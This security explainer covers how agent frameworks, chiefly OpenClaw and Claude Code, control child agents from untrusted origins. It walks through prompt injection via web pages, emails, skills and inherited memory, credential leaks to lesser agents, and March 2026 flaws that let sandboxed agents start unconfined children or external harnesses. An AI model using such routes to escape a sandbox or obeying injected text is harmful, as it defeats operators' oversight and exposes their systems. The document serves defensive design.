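# Policy controls on third-party and untrusted origins when AI agents create other agents

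## What a child agent is made of, and where each part can come from

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company database. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) lists planning, memory and tool use as abilities such a program typically has. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an open community that publishes security guidance for software developers. Most developers use an agent framework rather than build all this from scratch. The framework is the software that runs agents, gives them tools and enforces rules on them. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the framework and is responsible for what its agents do.

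Many frameworks now let one agent, the parent, start another, the child, to do part of its work. Starting a child while the parent is running is called spawning. The child's instructions, software or skills may come from someone the operator has never dealt with, so frameworks have rules about origin, meaning who wrote, supplied or runs a given part of an agent. Some of these rules block a child, and others let it run with fewer powers. A part is third-party if it comes from anyone other than the operator or the framework's maker.

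### Why and how an agent starts another

The usual reason to create a child agent is to save space in the parent's context window, the limited amount of text a language model can work with at once. Long jobs fill that window with clutter. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the manual for the coding agent Claude Code, recommends a child for any side task that would flood the main conversation with logs, search results or file contents that nobody will need again. The child works in its own context and returns a summary. Operators also use children to run work in parallel, or to give a job to a specialist with its own instructions. Returning only a summary makes oversight harder, because the parent and any person watching it don't see the material behind the summary.

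A spawn begins when the parent's model issues a request that names a kind of child and a task. The framework checks whether the parent may spawn children, finds the matching definition, and assembles the child from instructions, a model, tools, and any memory the parent passes down. It then starts the child, which makes its own model and tool calls until it has a result. The framework adds that result to the parent's context, and the parent continues. Most rules about origin apply between the request and the start, when the only consequence of refusing is that the task doesn't get done.

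*Sub-agents*, documentation from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a framework that strictly limits which kinds of agents a parent can create. The parent's code specifies a child by type and name, and the type must be one that the operator's own program exports. A parent therefore cannot fetch a new kind of agent from the internet and start it through this route. The child runs on the same machine as the parent but has its own database. The framework keeps a register of the children it has created, and the operator can add a check that rejects outside requests for any child not in the register. If the parent stops a child, the child's own children stop too.

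In Cloudflare's design, a developer decides in advance what can exist. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) points out that in many other systems, agents appear and disappear continuously, often on authority delegated by another agent, and people see little of each step. Older network security assumed a fairly stable set of users and services, which administrators registered before giving them access, but a child agent may be gone before an administrator knows about it.

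### The parts

The agent definition is the file or record that sets the child's instructions, tools and settings. In Claude Code it is a short text file with a name, a description, a list of tools, a model and a system prompt (the standing instruction the model reads first). The operator can write this file or, as Anthropic suggests, have Claude write it. It can also come in a plugin, an installable package that can contain definitions, skills and other components.

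The harness is the program that runs the child's loop of model calls and tool calls. Parent and child often share a harness, but they don't have to. OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework, can start other companies' harnesses as children. OpenClaw's *ACP agents* lists Claude Code, Cursor, Copilot and Gemini CLI among them. The model inside the harness is a separate part and may come from yet another company.

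Skills are bundles of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Users install them from registries where third parties can publish. Cai and colleagues compare these to software package registries, but note that a skill's text goes directly into the model's context.

A parent may also give its child all, some, or none of its memory as context. Any context it shares almost always has mixed origins. If the parent has read web pages and bug reports, for example, its memory contains text from everyone who wrote them.

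Credentials are the keys and tokens that let an agent act on other systems. They normally come from the operator, and the danger is that they reach agents that should not have them. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes a coding assistant that holds a powerful GitHub token and leaks it to a lesser agent when handing over a task. An outsider who can get a request to the lesser agent can then make a private repository public or delete it. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

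The last part is the host, the computer on which the child runs. A local child runs on the operator's machine, while a remote agent runs on someone else's. The parent reaches a remote agent through a protocol such as A2A (Agent2Agent), in which the agent publishes a description of itself and its address in a document called an agent card. The operator sees the card and the agent's answers, but not its definition, harness or model.

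A child agent often can't be classed as a whole as third-party or not, because its parts can come from different sources. It can have a definition from the operator, a skill from a stranger and a model from a large company. A rule that checks the origin of only one of these parts allows the others in unchecked.

### How a hostile part does harm

A bad component in ordinary software does damage by running code. Harnesses, plugins and the scripts inside skills can do the same. An agent's components can also do damage as plain text through prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it and written to make the agent follow an outsider's instructions. This works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of words, and nothing reliably marks which is which. Prompt injection ranks first in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications,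 according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give the example of an agent that has to book a hotel for a conference in Berlin. It searches the web, finds a blog that mentions a corporate discount, and installs a piece of software the blog recommends. Nobody vetted the blog or the software when the operator deployed the agent, because neither was connected to it yet. Traditional software declares its components in advance, so someone can check each one before release, but an agent acquires some of its components while it works.

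*Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities*, a lesson from the software security company Snyk, describes a package on a public code registry that impersonated the email service Postmark and sent users' emails to an outsider. Nobody had checked that the publisher was the company behind Postmark. In July 2025, someone inserted harmful instructions for the agent into Amazon's own coding extension. Checking the publisher's name would not have caught this, because the extension did come from Amazon.

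### OWASP's category for these risks

Security specialists call the outside sources of a system's components its supply chain. In December 2025, OWASP released a Top 10 list of risks for agent applications. The launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), lists the fourth risk as ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the project, says this entry covers third-party tools, packs of prompts, extensions, agent cards and whole external agents that an agent loads while running and trusts without strong verification. Child agents from outside sources are clearly included.

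OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors and a review board with members from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. The list is better read as an agreed vocabulary than as a measure of how often each risk occurs. The categories also overlap. Sotiropoulos puts agent cards under supply chain, but his example of an attacker who registers a fake agent with a copied description appears under ASI07, insecure communication between agents. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) found scenarios involving software packages in all ten categories of the Top 10. OWASP's own threat guide of the same month seems inconsistent. Its text says that supply-chain risk needs no new entry because an older list covers it, but its table of threats a few pages later has an entry called Supply Chain Compromise.

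An operator can learn from a category like this that external agents need checking, but not which checks to make. Splitting origin into separate questions helps identify them.

### Four questions a policy can ask

*Who requested the spawn?* This is the easiest of the four questions to answer, because the framework's own records can identify the parent. Cloudflare, for example, gives every child a path that lists its ancestors back to the top-level agent. Such a record doesn't show why the parent spawned the child, so a spawn caused by a poisoned web page looks the same as any other.

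The evidence for who wrote the definition is the place the file came from, the publisher's account at the registry, a digital signature or a cryptographic hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, so a matching hash shows that the file is the one somebody approved earlier. A signature also shows who vouched for it. Neither shows that the contents are harmless. The same evidence and the same limit apply to skills.

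*Who runs the child?* The harness of a local child is known because the framework started it. For a remote child, the operator can verify the address and perhaps a signature on the agent card, which establishes whose server is answering but not what that server runs. OWASP noted in December 2025 that cryptographic attestation for language models, meaning technical proof of which model is running, did not yet exist, and recommended controlled hosting and monitoring instead.

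A certificate can't show what content has shaped a child agent, because that changes each time the child reads something. The only evidence is a log of what entered the child's context and where it came from, starting with whatever the child inherited. Content is the hardest part of a child's origin to write a rule for. It is also the most important part to check when the child's files have all passed their checks, because prompt injection can still change what the child does.

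### What a framework can do with the answers

The system that starts a child agent can refuse to start it, or can permit only agents on an allowlist. It can also start the child with reduced powers, for instance without the ability to run commands, or ask a person to approve it first. It can isolate the child in a sandbox, which limits the files, programs and networks the child can reach. It can also verify a signature or hash before loading anything.

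Most of these rest on two older principles of computer security, least privilege and failing closed. Least privilege means that a program should hold only the powers its task requires, which limits what it can misuse if it turns out to be hostile. A related rule, narrowing of authority, lets a child receive only powers that its parent holds. Failing closed means refusing a request unless a check clearly approves it. A system that fails open proceeds anyway, so an attacker can get past the check by making it fail. Vulners' *OpenClaw*, a copy of one of that framework's security advisories, describes an example. When a sandboxed parent started an outside harness, the child could end up running outside the sandbox, and after a fix OpenClaw refuses such attempts.

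### A code reviewer with many suppliers

Suppose a software company's parent agent has just fixed a bug and spawns a code reviewer to check the fix before it is merged. The reviewer's definition comes from a plugin that one of the company's engineers installed last month. The definition requires a security review skill, which comes from a public registry. The harness belongs to another company, and the parent starts it on the engineer's laptop.

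| Part | Origin | What it could do if hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The plugin's author | Set instructions to overlook certain flaws; request more tools than a reviewer needs |
| Skill | An unknown publisher on the registry | Slip in instructions under the name of review advice; run a script |
| Harness | Another company | Ignore the limits that the parent's framework sets; send code elsewhere |
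| Model | The harness's maker or its supplier | Give bad judgements that are hard to tell from honest mistakes |
| Inherited context | The parent, plus whoever wrote the bug report it read | Carry a prompt injection into the child |
| Credentials | The software company | Nothing alone; they set how far any other hostile part can reach |
| Host | The engineer's laptop | Little, unless someone has already broken into it; a remote host could keep the code and invent the review |

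The company's own parent agent requested this spawn, so a policy that checked only the requester would let everything through. A policy that checked the definition would identify the plugin's author and could require a signature, but that signature covers a skill only if the skill ships inside the signed package. Here the skill comes from a registry, under a different publisher's name. The harness may come from a reputable firm and still be outside the rules of the framework that started it. The bug report was written by a member of the public, so it has no publisher to verify.

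Least privilege helps a good deal. A reviewer needs to read code, but not to change files or hold the company's GitHub token. If the framework removes those powers and the outside harness respects the limits, a hostile skill can no longer delete a repository. It can still produce a false review, because the reviewer must be able to write reviews. That review then goes back as text to the parent, which has permission to merge the change.

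## OpenClaw: refusing to start outside agents from a sandbox

A sandboxed agent in OpenClaw cannot start another company's harness, even one that the operator has installed, logged in to and allowlisted. These harnesses run outside OpenClaw's sandbox, so without this rule a sandboxed agent could create an unconfined child agent.

OpenClaw runs through a program called the Gateway, which connects agents to chat services such as Discord and Telegram. Each running agent has a session with its own transcript. The operator decides which agents, if any, run in a sandbox, so the rule against starting outside agents from a sandbox has no effect when sandboxing is off.

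### Native children and external harnesses

A native sub-agent runs in OpenClaw's own harness. Its configuration comes from an agent the operator has already set up, often the parent. Because OpenClaw runs the sub-agent's loop, it controls which tools the sub-agent has and whether it is sandboxed.

An external child is a separate program, such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. OpenClaw reaches it through the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), which lets one program control another company's coding agent. An ACP child runs on the same machine as the Gateway, whereas A2A is the protocol for remote agents.

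OpenClaw's manual describes how OpenClaw and the harness divide control once such a child is running. OpenClaw controls which harnesses may start, where messages go and how results come back. The harness controls its own login, models, file access and tools, and by default it can't call OpenClaw's tools.

The operator has to install a plugin called acpx before OpenClaw can start outside agents. The first time an agent asks for a particular harness, OpenClaw may download its adapter, the software that connects the harness to ACP. A spawn request can therefore bring new third-party code onto the machine, even though the operator approved only the plugin.

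An agent's name doesn't always show what kind of child agent it will be. An operator can configure an agent called "reviewer" that runs Claude Code, and OpenClaw looks up what the name maps to before it starts anything.

### The checks on a spawn request

A parent requests a child by calling a tool named `sessions_spawn`. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference*, the request needs only a task. Optional fields name the target agent, choose between a native and an external child, and state whether the child must run in a sandbox. If the parent gives only a task, it gets a native child. In the earlier code reviewer example, the parent could request a native reviewer or Claude Code, and the two requests would go through different checks. If a request fails any of its checks, the child does not start.

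A parent agent needs the spawn tool to start another agent. OpenClaw groups tools into profiles, and the coding and messaging profiles include the spawn tool, but the minimal profile doesn't. Rules for a chat channel, model provider, sandbox or agent can still remove it.

#### Depth and number of children

OpenClaw assigns the main agent a depth of 0, and each generation of children is one level deeper. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives 5 as both the default depth limit and the highest an operator can set. Native children at depths 1 to 4 may therefore spawn further children, and they get tools for checking on them. A child at depth 5 cannot spawn children and does not get these tools. Each session can have five active children at a time by default, and an operator can raise this limit to 20.

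These defaults are much looser than in July 2026, when OpenClaw's default depth was 1 and children could not spawn agents of their own. With five children per session, the old default allowed five descendants at once. The new one allows 3,905 in theory (5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125), though a separate cap on concurrent runs, 8 by default, would keep most of them waiting.

Each parent receives reports only from its direct children, so whatever a child at depth 5 found on the web passes through four other children before it reaches the main agent. An operator who wants to know where a claim came from has to read the transcripts.

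External children can't call `sessions_spawn` by default because they don't have OpenClaw's tools. But Claude Code can start its own subagents, as Anthropic's manual describes, and OpenClaw's depth limit presumably doesn't count them.

#### Two allowlists with opposite defaults

For native children, the setting `subagents.allowAgents` lists the agents that a parent may name as targets. By default the list contains just the parent's own id, so an agent can start only copies of itself. An operator can widen the list by adding ids, or by entering an asterisk to permit every configured agent (OpenClaw, *Thread-bound sub-agent sessions*).

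Even the asterisk doesn't let a parent bring in a new agent from outside. Every target must already exist in the operator's configuration, and if the operator deletes an agent but leaves its id on the list, OpenClaw rejects requests for it. This has nearly the same effect as Cloudflare's design. With a stricter setting, off by default, OpenClaw also rejects any request that doesn't name its target.

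External harnesses have their own allowlist, `acp.allowedAgents`. OpenClaw checks it only if the operator has written one, which suggests that without a list every available harness is permitted. OpenClaw's configuration reference shows that the ACP feature is also on by default. If a request for an external child names no harness, OpenClaw uses the operator's chosen default, according to OpenClaw's *Start ACP sessions*.

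So the list for other companies' software starts out open, even though the list for agents that the operator configured starts out nearly closed. The operator has to install the plugin and log in to each harness first, and these steps mostly serve as an allowlist, but they are a weaker form of consent. Someone who has Claude Code and Gemini CLI on the same machine, and installed acpx to use Claude Code, has probably made Gemini CLI available to agents without deciding to.

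#### The sandbox settings

A spawn request can set its sandbox field to "inherit", the default, or to "require". The name "inherit" is slightly misleading, because the operator's configuration of the target agent determines whether a native child runs in a sandbox. OpenClaw doesn't add a sandbox to a target that has none, and it refuses the spawn if the parent is in a sandbox and the target would run outside one.

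With "require", OpenClaw refuses any target that would run outside a sandbox, whether or not the parent is sandboxed. An unsandboxed parent can use it when giving a child a risky job, such as reading web pages by unknown authors. It works only for native children. A request for an external harness always fails, because OpenClaw has no sandbox to put the harness in.

Under sandbox inheritance, every spawn from a sandboxed session produces either a sandboxed child or no child, so all of the session's descendants are sandboxed too. This holds only if every route to creating a child applies the check. If one route skips it, a child can run outside the sandbox, and the inheritance rule doesn't confine any children that child starts afterwards.

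### Why an external harness would be a way out

According to OpenClaw's *ACP agents delivery model*, the technical reason for the block is that external harnesses run directly on the host and OpenClaw's sandbox policy does not apply to them. What a harness can read and change depends on its own permissions and the folder it starts in.

Suppose an operator sandboxes an agent because it reads email from strangers. One email contains a prompt injection, and the agent starts following the outsider's instructions. The sandbox limits the damage to what is inside it. But if the agent could start Claude Code on the host, it could get around that limit without finding a flaw in the sandbox. It would only have to describe a task in ordinary language, and the Gateway would start an unconfined child to do it. This is the confused deputy problem from the GitHub example, with the Gateway as the deputy.

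One objection to a flat refusal is that it doesn't account for the protections outside harnesses have of their own. Some ask a person before they change files or run commands. For OpenAI's Codex, OpenClaw copies the sandbox mode from the settings on the host into the child's settings. An external child may therefore already be quite well confined.

The objection has some force for a single harness that an operator has configured carefully. It is weaker as an argument about defaults, because protections differ between harnesses and OpenClaw would have to verify each harness's protections before relying on them. Permission requests also work only when someone is there to answer them, and often nobody is when a child agent runs in the background. OpenClaw's *ACP agents troubleshooting* suggests fixing the error that results when a harness needs permission and can't ask by approving everything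 automatically, which turns off the protection that the objection relies on.

A better solution might be to run the harness inside the sandbox. OpenClaw's developers may have this in mind, since ACP sessions "currently" run on the host, according to the manual. One obstacle is probably the login, because each harness needs its own company's credentials on the machine, and moving those into the sandbox would expose them to the agent it is supposed to contain.

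A sandboxed agent could also try to send its request to an agent already running outside the sandbox instead of spawning a new one. OpenClaw lets unsandboxed agents message each other's sessions by default, but a sandboxed agent can message only the sessions it spawned. Without that restriction, the block on external harnesses would be easy to get around.

### What a confined agent loses

The block stops a sandboxed agent from using any external harness. The agent loses the harness's own tools, and it can't resume a coding session that an engineer began in Claude Code, because only external children can do that. The restriction mainly affects careful operators, since an operator who never set up a sandbox can use every harness.

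OpenClaw documents two alternatives. The sandboxed agent can start a native child, or someone can start the harness from an unsandboxed session. The first will often be good enough for the code reviewer, because a native child can run on a different model from its parent's if the operator has configured one. The company can then still get a second opinion from another supplier's model.

The second alternative keeps the harness but gives up the confinement, which is reasonable if a person starts the harness and writes the task. If an unsandboxed agent starts it in response to a message from the sandboxed one, the untrusted text still reaches the host through that additional agent.

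OpenClaw also leaves the external option out of a sandboxed agent's instructions, so the agent doesn't waste time on requests that will fail. The check is still necessary, because the agent could learn of the option from a web page or an email.

### How the rules combine

The table below covers each combination of parent, child and allowlist, assuming the request passes the other checks and uses the default sandbox setting. "Listed" means the target passes the allowlist for its kind. If the operator hasn't written an allowlist for external harnesses, every external harness counts as listed.

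| Parent | Child | Target listed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sandboxed | Native | Yes | The child starts, in a sandbox or not according to its own configuration |
| Not sandboxed | Native | No | OpenClaw refuses |
| Not sandboxed | External | Yes | The harness starts on the host, outside OpenClaw's sandbox |
| Not sandboxed | External | No | OpenClaw refuses |
| Sandboxed | Native | Yes | The child starts only if it would run in a sandbox too |
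| Sandboxed | Native | No | OpenClaw refuses |
| Sandboxed | External | Yes | OpenClaw refuses |
| Sandboxed | External | No | OpenClaw refuses |

If the parent of the code reviewer runs in a sandbox and asks for Claude Code, the request fails even if the operator adds Claude Code to the list. The same request succeeds when the parent runs outside a sandbox, unless the sandbox setting is "require". That setting also limits native children to targets that run in a sandbox.

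An external harness started by an unsandboxed parent has unrestricted access to the host, but the parent may already have similar access. In that case, an attacker who takes control of the parent gains little by starting the harness. The attacker gains more if the operator has limited the parent in some other way, for example by removing its ability to run commands, because the harness has its own tools.

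### Three missing checks in March 2026

In early March 2026, three security advisories for OpenClaw became public within about a week. Each described a different way to create a child agent without OpenClaw applying its sandbox inheritance rule.

The earliest flaw let a sandboxed session start a native child under a different agent whose configuration had the sandbox turned off. This was possible because OpenClaw didn't enforce the parent's confinement when one agent spawned a child under another. *GHSA-p7gr-f84w-hqg5* (2026), in GitLab's advisory database, is dated 2 March and lists every version before 2026.3.1 as affected and 2026.3.1 as the fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026) reproduces the flaw's public record, published on 21 March in CVE, the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

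The OSV database rates the severity of the vulnerability at 7.7 out of 10 (high), while GitLab's rates it at 5.8 (medium). The scores use different versions of the scoring system and different assumptions about the harm. The higher score is based on an attacker being able to read, change and disable a great deal, and the lower one on only limited changes to data. Neither is a good guide to the risk for a particular installation, because what a child agent can do outside the sandbox depends on what the operator keeps on the machine.

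The allowlist would have limited this flaw. Its current default lets a parent name only itself as a target, so a sandboxed parent would have had no unsandboxed agent to choose. The flaw affected operators who had allowed other agents and left at least one of them unsandboxed.

GitLab's *GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3* (2026), dated one day later, 3 March, describes the external-harness flaw used earlier as an example of failing open. The flaw affects all versions before 2026.3.2 and has a severity of 8. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25423*, the security firm's record of the same flaw, attributes it to the spawn tool, which enforced sandbox inheritance for native children but had no equivalent check for external ones. Version 2026.3.2 made OpenClaw refuse to start external harnesses from a sandboxed parent and reject "require" for them. Before that, a parent could apparently ask for a sandboxed child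 and get one without a sandbox.

That fix covered requests that agents made through the spawn tool. People can also start an external harness by typing a command in a chat with the agent. Miggo's *GHSA 9q36 67vc rrwg*, the security company's copy of the third advisory, explains that the code behind this command set up the external session without first checking whether the chat belonged to a sandboxed session. Only an authorised user could exploit this, and only if the operator had ACP enabled with a working plugin.

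This third flaw is CVE-2026-27646. MITRE's *CVE-2026-27646* (2026), the official catalogue record, says it became public on 8 March. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27646* (2026) lists all versions before 2026.3.7 as affected and 2026.3.7 as the fix, and rates the flaw 6.1 (medium).

### Why the last fix used one shared guard

After version 2026.3.2, OpenClaw had the right rule for external harnesses in the code for the spawn tool, but the code for the chat command didn't check it. The developers then wrote a single guard that decides whether a session may start an external harness, and both the tool and the command now call it before any harness starts. They also added automated tests confirming that the command refuses sandboxed sessions and still works for other sessions.

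Copies of a security rule tend to become inconsistent. A developer may tighten one and forget the other, or add a new way to start an agent without knowing that the rule exists. With one shared guard, a change to the rule applies to every route that uses the guard. The underlying principle is called complete mediation, which requires a check on every attempt to access a protected resource.

The shared guard nearly achieves this, but the code for each route still has to call it. A developer who adds a third route could leave the call out, much as happened with the chat command. Putting the check inside the function that sets up an external session would be safer, because no route could then avoid it. Operators of other frameworks can apply this lesson by asking for a list of every way an agent can start, including commands, scheduled jobs and resumed sessions, and testing the rule on each.

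GitLab's *GHSA-6c4r-g249-wv3c* (2026), dated 2 July, reports a smaller leak, in which a child of a sandboxed parent could receive the real path of the host's workspace folder in its prompt. The leak did not let the child escape the sandbox. Checks on targets or runtimes would not have caught it, because OpenClaw itself put the path in the text it passed to the child.

### What sandbox inheritance doesn't cover

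The July advisory also restates that OpenClaw's developers treat logged-in operators and installed plugins as trusted, unless something crosses a separate boundary such as a sandbox or an allowlist. Under the same approach, the spawn rules check which agent a parent names and where the child will run, but not who wrote the child's skills, which may come from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill registry. A native child on the allowlist and inside the sandbox can therefore still load a malicious skill.

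Credentials are another gap. Each native child uses the credentials of the agent it runs as, but OpenClaw adds shared credentials as a fallback and doesn't yet support fully separate credentials for each agent. A reviewer agent that an operator sets up with few credentials of its own may therefore still be able to use the shared ones. Credentials can give the child access to systems outside the sandbox, even though the sandbox limits which files and programs it can reach.

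A child can also inherit the parent's conversation. By default, a child starts with a clean transcript, but one that gets its own chat thread normally starts with a copy of the parent's. A parent can request a copy for any native child that runs as the same agent, but OpenClaw doesn't allow this for a child that runs as a different agent. This restriction prevents the parent from passing the whole transcript to another agent automatically, although the parent can still repeat any of it in the task. Researchers have used OpenClaw to test what a child picks up through inherited memory.

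### Changes in the autumn of 2026

OpenClaw's developers have kept the block on external harnesses since March, and by late October they had extended the same reasoning from sandboxes to people. An operator can restrict what particular people, groups or channels may ask an agent to do, which is useful in a group chat where some members are trusted less than others. A person under such a restriction can now get the agent to start only background helpers of the same agent, and those helpers inherit the restriction. OpenClaw refuses to start an external harness if it can't enforce the inherited limits on tools and files.

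Child agents started before this change have no record of whose request led to them. Their existing tool limits still apply, but OpenClaw advises operators to start new child agents so that the new limit on spawning also applies.

A parent can also start a child under the authority of a particular participant in a shared conversation. OpenClaw's manual cautions that choosing a person this way doesn't establish that they requested or approved the work. The record therefore identifies whose permissions the child used, but an investigator would need other evidence to establish who requested the work.

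Another change concerns visible children, the sub-agents that a person can open and talk to directly. OpenClaw normally withholds messaging and session tools from sub-agents so that they communicate only with their parents. According to OpenClaw's manual from late November, visible children do get these tools, because people use these sub-agents like ordinary sessions. The mid-October manual did not mention this exception. A visible child can therefore send messages without waiting for its parent to review them, but it is still subject to the limits on depth and number and to those inherited from the sandbox, the channel and the requesting person.

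The October rule doesn't apply to the ordinary tool policies that an operator sets for an agent, a profile or the whole installation. If an operator uses such a policy to stop an agent outside the sandbox from running commands, the agent can apparently still start Claude Code, which can run commands, as long as the agent has the spawn tool and ACP is available. The operator can prevent this by putting the agent in a sandbox, removing the spawn tool or turning ACP off.

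## Claude Code: agents shipped in plugins get fewer powers

Unlike OpenClaw, Claude Code takes into account who wrote a child agent's definition, though only roughly, because it uses the file's folder as a stand-in for the author. It starts agents from plugins like any others, but ignores three settings in their definitions that it would obey if the same file were in the user's own folder. Anthropic's only explanation for this rule is "for security reasons".

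### Where definitions live

Claude Code reads agent definitions from five places. An organisation's administrators can put them in a managed folder on every developer's machine. A user can pass some on the command line for a single session. A project can have its own in `.claude/agents/`, which is downloaded with the rest of the repository. The user's personal definitions are in `~/.claude/agents/` and work in every project. Plugins can include theirs in an `agents/` folder.

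When two definitions have the same name, managed ones take precedence, followed by those from the command line, the project, the user and finally plugins. Two independent guides, The Prompt Shelf and claude.nagdy.me, give this order. If two files in one folder share a name, Claude Code loads whichever the file system returns first.

A project's agents take precedence over the user's, so a repository downloaded from a stranger can replace the user's own reviewer, or even the built-in Explore agent. To limit the damage, Claude Code lets a project's agents run before the user trusts its folder, but skips their hooks and doesn't connect any new tool servers that their files define. Google's Gemini CLI asks the user before it trusts a project's agents at all.

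A plugin agent can't take over a name in this way, because Claude Code puts the plugin's name in front of the agent's. It may not need to take over a name to get work, because Claude chooses a child by comparing the task with each agent's description, which the plugin's author writes. A broad description, with a phrase such as "use proactively", can lead Claude to give the agent work that nobody intended for it. Users can block particular agents, but by default Claude may start any agent whose definition has loaded. OpenClaw's default allowlist for native children is much tighter.

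### The three fields that plugins can't use

The `hooks` field lists commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, such as before each tool call or when the agent finishes. A prompt injection works only if a model acts on it, and a permission request may still block that action. Hooks avoid both obstacles because Claude Code runs them directly, so a hostile plugin author could use one to run code on the user's machine as soon as the agent started work.

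The `mcpServers` field connects the agent to MCP servers, programs that supply tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The agent's file can name a server that the session already uses or define a new one. A new server connects when the child starts, and its tools go to the child but not to the parent, which is an exception to the narrowing of authority. A hostile author could use this field to start a program on the user's machine or connect the child to a remote server that collects whatever the child sends. The server could also put instructions in its answers. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* says that the company doesn't security-audit any MCP server, although it reviews those in its own directory against listing criteria.

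The `permissionMode` field affects which actions need the user's approval. In `acceptEdits` mode, the agent changes files without asking, and in `bypassPermissions` mode, it skips nearly all approval requests. An attacker would most likely choose `bypassPermissions`, but since version 2.1.267 an agent definition can't switch it on in a session where the user hasn't. If the session is already in one of the permissive modes, the child agent runs in that mode regardless of its file. Refusing this field to plugins therefore matters less than it used to. It mainly stops a plugin agent from giving itself `acceptEdits`, or an automatic mode in which a classifier makes the decisions, when the user expects to be asked.

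### What a plugin agent can still do

Anthropic's *Plugins reference* lists the fields a plugin agent may set: `name`, `description`, `model`, `effort`, `maxTurns`, `tools`, `disallowedTools`, `skills`, `memory`, `background`, `omitClaudeMd` and `isolation`. Most are harmless or can only restrict the agent.

If a plugin agent's definition leaves out `tools`, the agent inherits most of the tools in the main conversation. These normally include the command line, file editing and any MCP servers the user has connected. A plugin agent with no special settings can therefore ask to do almost anything the parent can, though the usual permission checks still apply to each call. It can also start child agents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation.

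The `memory` field gives the agent a folder that lasts across sessions, and Claude Code adds the start of the folder's main file to the agent's instructions each session. If a web page tricks the agent into saving a bad instruction there, that instruction may reappear in later sessions. Turning memory on also enables the tools for reading, writing and editing files, so a short `tools` list may not include every tool the agent can use.

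With `omitClaudeMd`, the agent starts without the user's and the project's CLAUDE.md files, which contain standing instructions for Claude. Only the organisation's managed instructions still load. A team that writes "never change the payments folder" in its project file can't assume a plugin agent has read it. A permission rule would be safer, because the harness enforces it.

Claude Code scans every child agent's report to its parent for text that imitates Claude Code's own system messages, and changes any it finds so that it reads as ordinary text. It also adds a header stating that nothing in the report carries the user's authority, and a warning line if the report mentions certain permission settings. These measures make it harder to pass off a report as an instruction, but they don't stop a false review that reads like an ordinary one.

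### Ignoring a field can remove a safeguard

When a plugin agent's file contains one of the three forbidden fields, Claude Code ignores the field and still loads the agent. This is the right result if the field was an attack. But hooks and permission modes can also restrict an agent, and ignoring those fields removes the restrictions too.

Anthropic's manual gives the example of an agent that answers questions about a database through the command line, with a hook that checks each command and blocks any that would change the data. If that definition ships in a plugin, the agent keeps the command line but loses the check. Similarly, a plugin agent that sets `permissionMode` to `plan`, a mode for planning before making changes, falls back to the parent's mode. Refusing to load such agents would be safer, though it would annoy authors whose agents work well enough without the ignored field.

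Claude Code is also more lenient with broken files from plugins than with broken files from users. If it can't parse the settings at the top of a user's or project's agent file, it skips the file. If the file comes from a plugin, it loads the agent anyway and ignores every field, presumably including any list of tools the author meant to withhold. So a typing mistake in a plugin could turn a read-only reviewer into one that can ask to edit files. Authors can find such mistakes with a validation command, but they don't have to run it.

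### One reviewer, installed in two ways

Suppose the software company from the earlier example defines its code reviewer in a file that has no list of tools. The file sets `acceptEdits`, defines a new MCP server for the company's bug tracker, and includes a hook that blocks dangerous shell commands. The table compares what happens when an engineer saves the file in a personal folder with what happens when the same file comes in a plugin called `review-kit`. In both cases, the main session is in the default mode, which asks for approval.

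| Setting in the file | In the engineer's own folder | In the plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `reviewer` | `review-kit:reviewer` |
| No list of tools | Inherits most of the session's tools | The same |
| `permissionMode` | Changes files without asking | Asks for approval, as the parent would |
| `mcpServers` | Connects to the bug tracker when it starts | Can use only servers that the session already has |
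| `hooks` | The script checks every shell command | The script doesn't run; ordinary permission checks apply |

The plugin version is the worse reviewer if its author is honest, because it can't see the bug reports, interrupts the engineer more often, and has lost its own safety check. But it is safer if the author is hostile, because it lacks the server and the script, which are the most likely places for an attack. Even so, a hostile author could use either version to read the code and return a false review.

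An engineer who wants the missing features can copy the file from the plugin into a personal or project folder, as Anthropic suggests. In the personal folder, the hooks and the new server work without another trust check. Claude Code cannot detect whether the engineer read the file first, so it treats a stranger's definition the same as one the engineer wrote. The copy at least doesn't change when the plugin's author publishes an update.

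### Plugins can have hooks and servers of their own

A hostile author can get two of the three powers, hooks and MCP servers, back by moving them to other files in the same plugin. Anthropic tells plugin authors to put hooks in `hooks/hooks.json` and MCP servers in `.mcp.json`. Hooks and servers defined there apply whenever the plugin is on, not just while one agent is running. The hooks can respond to the start of a session or to any tool call, and the servers start automatically.

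Plugins can also include monitors, which are shell commands that run outside the sandbox for the whole session and send their output to Claude. According to Anthropic's reference for plugin files, a plugin can make one of its agents the main agent, and that agent's instructions then replace Claude Code's default instructions.

Anthropic says in its introduction to plugins that "what the plugin runs, it runs as you." Red Hat (2026) adds that if an attacker compromises any part of the developer's release process, every machine that installs or updates the plugin is at risk.

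So the limit on agents offers little protection to someone who installs a hostile plugin without inspecting it. It is more useful to a reviewer, who can find the plugin's hooks and servers in a few known places without reading the settings of every agent file. Claude Code also lists these components before installation, at least for some plugins. For plugins from local or custom marketplaces, where a list would help most, it may show only a note that it will discover the components at installation.

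The limit also makes hooks easier for administrators to control. An organisation can use the `allowManagedHooksOnly` setting to block hooks from every plugin except those it has forced on. If plugin agents could also define hooks, Claude Code would have to block those too, and developers can easily miss a second route, as they did with OpenClaw's chat command.

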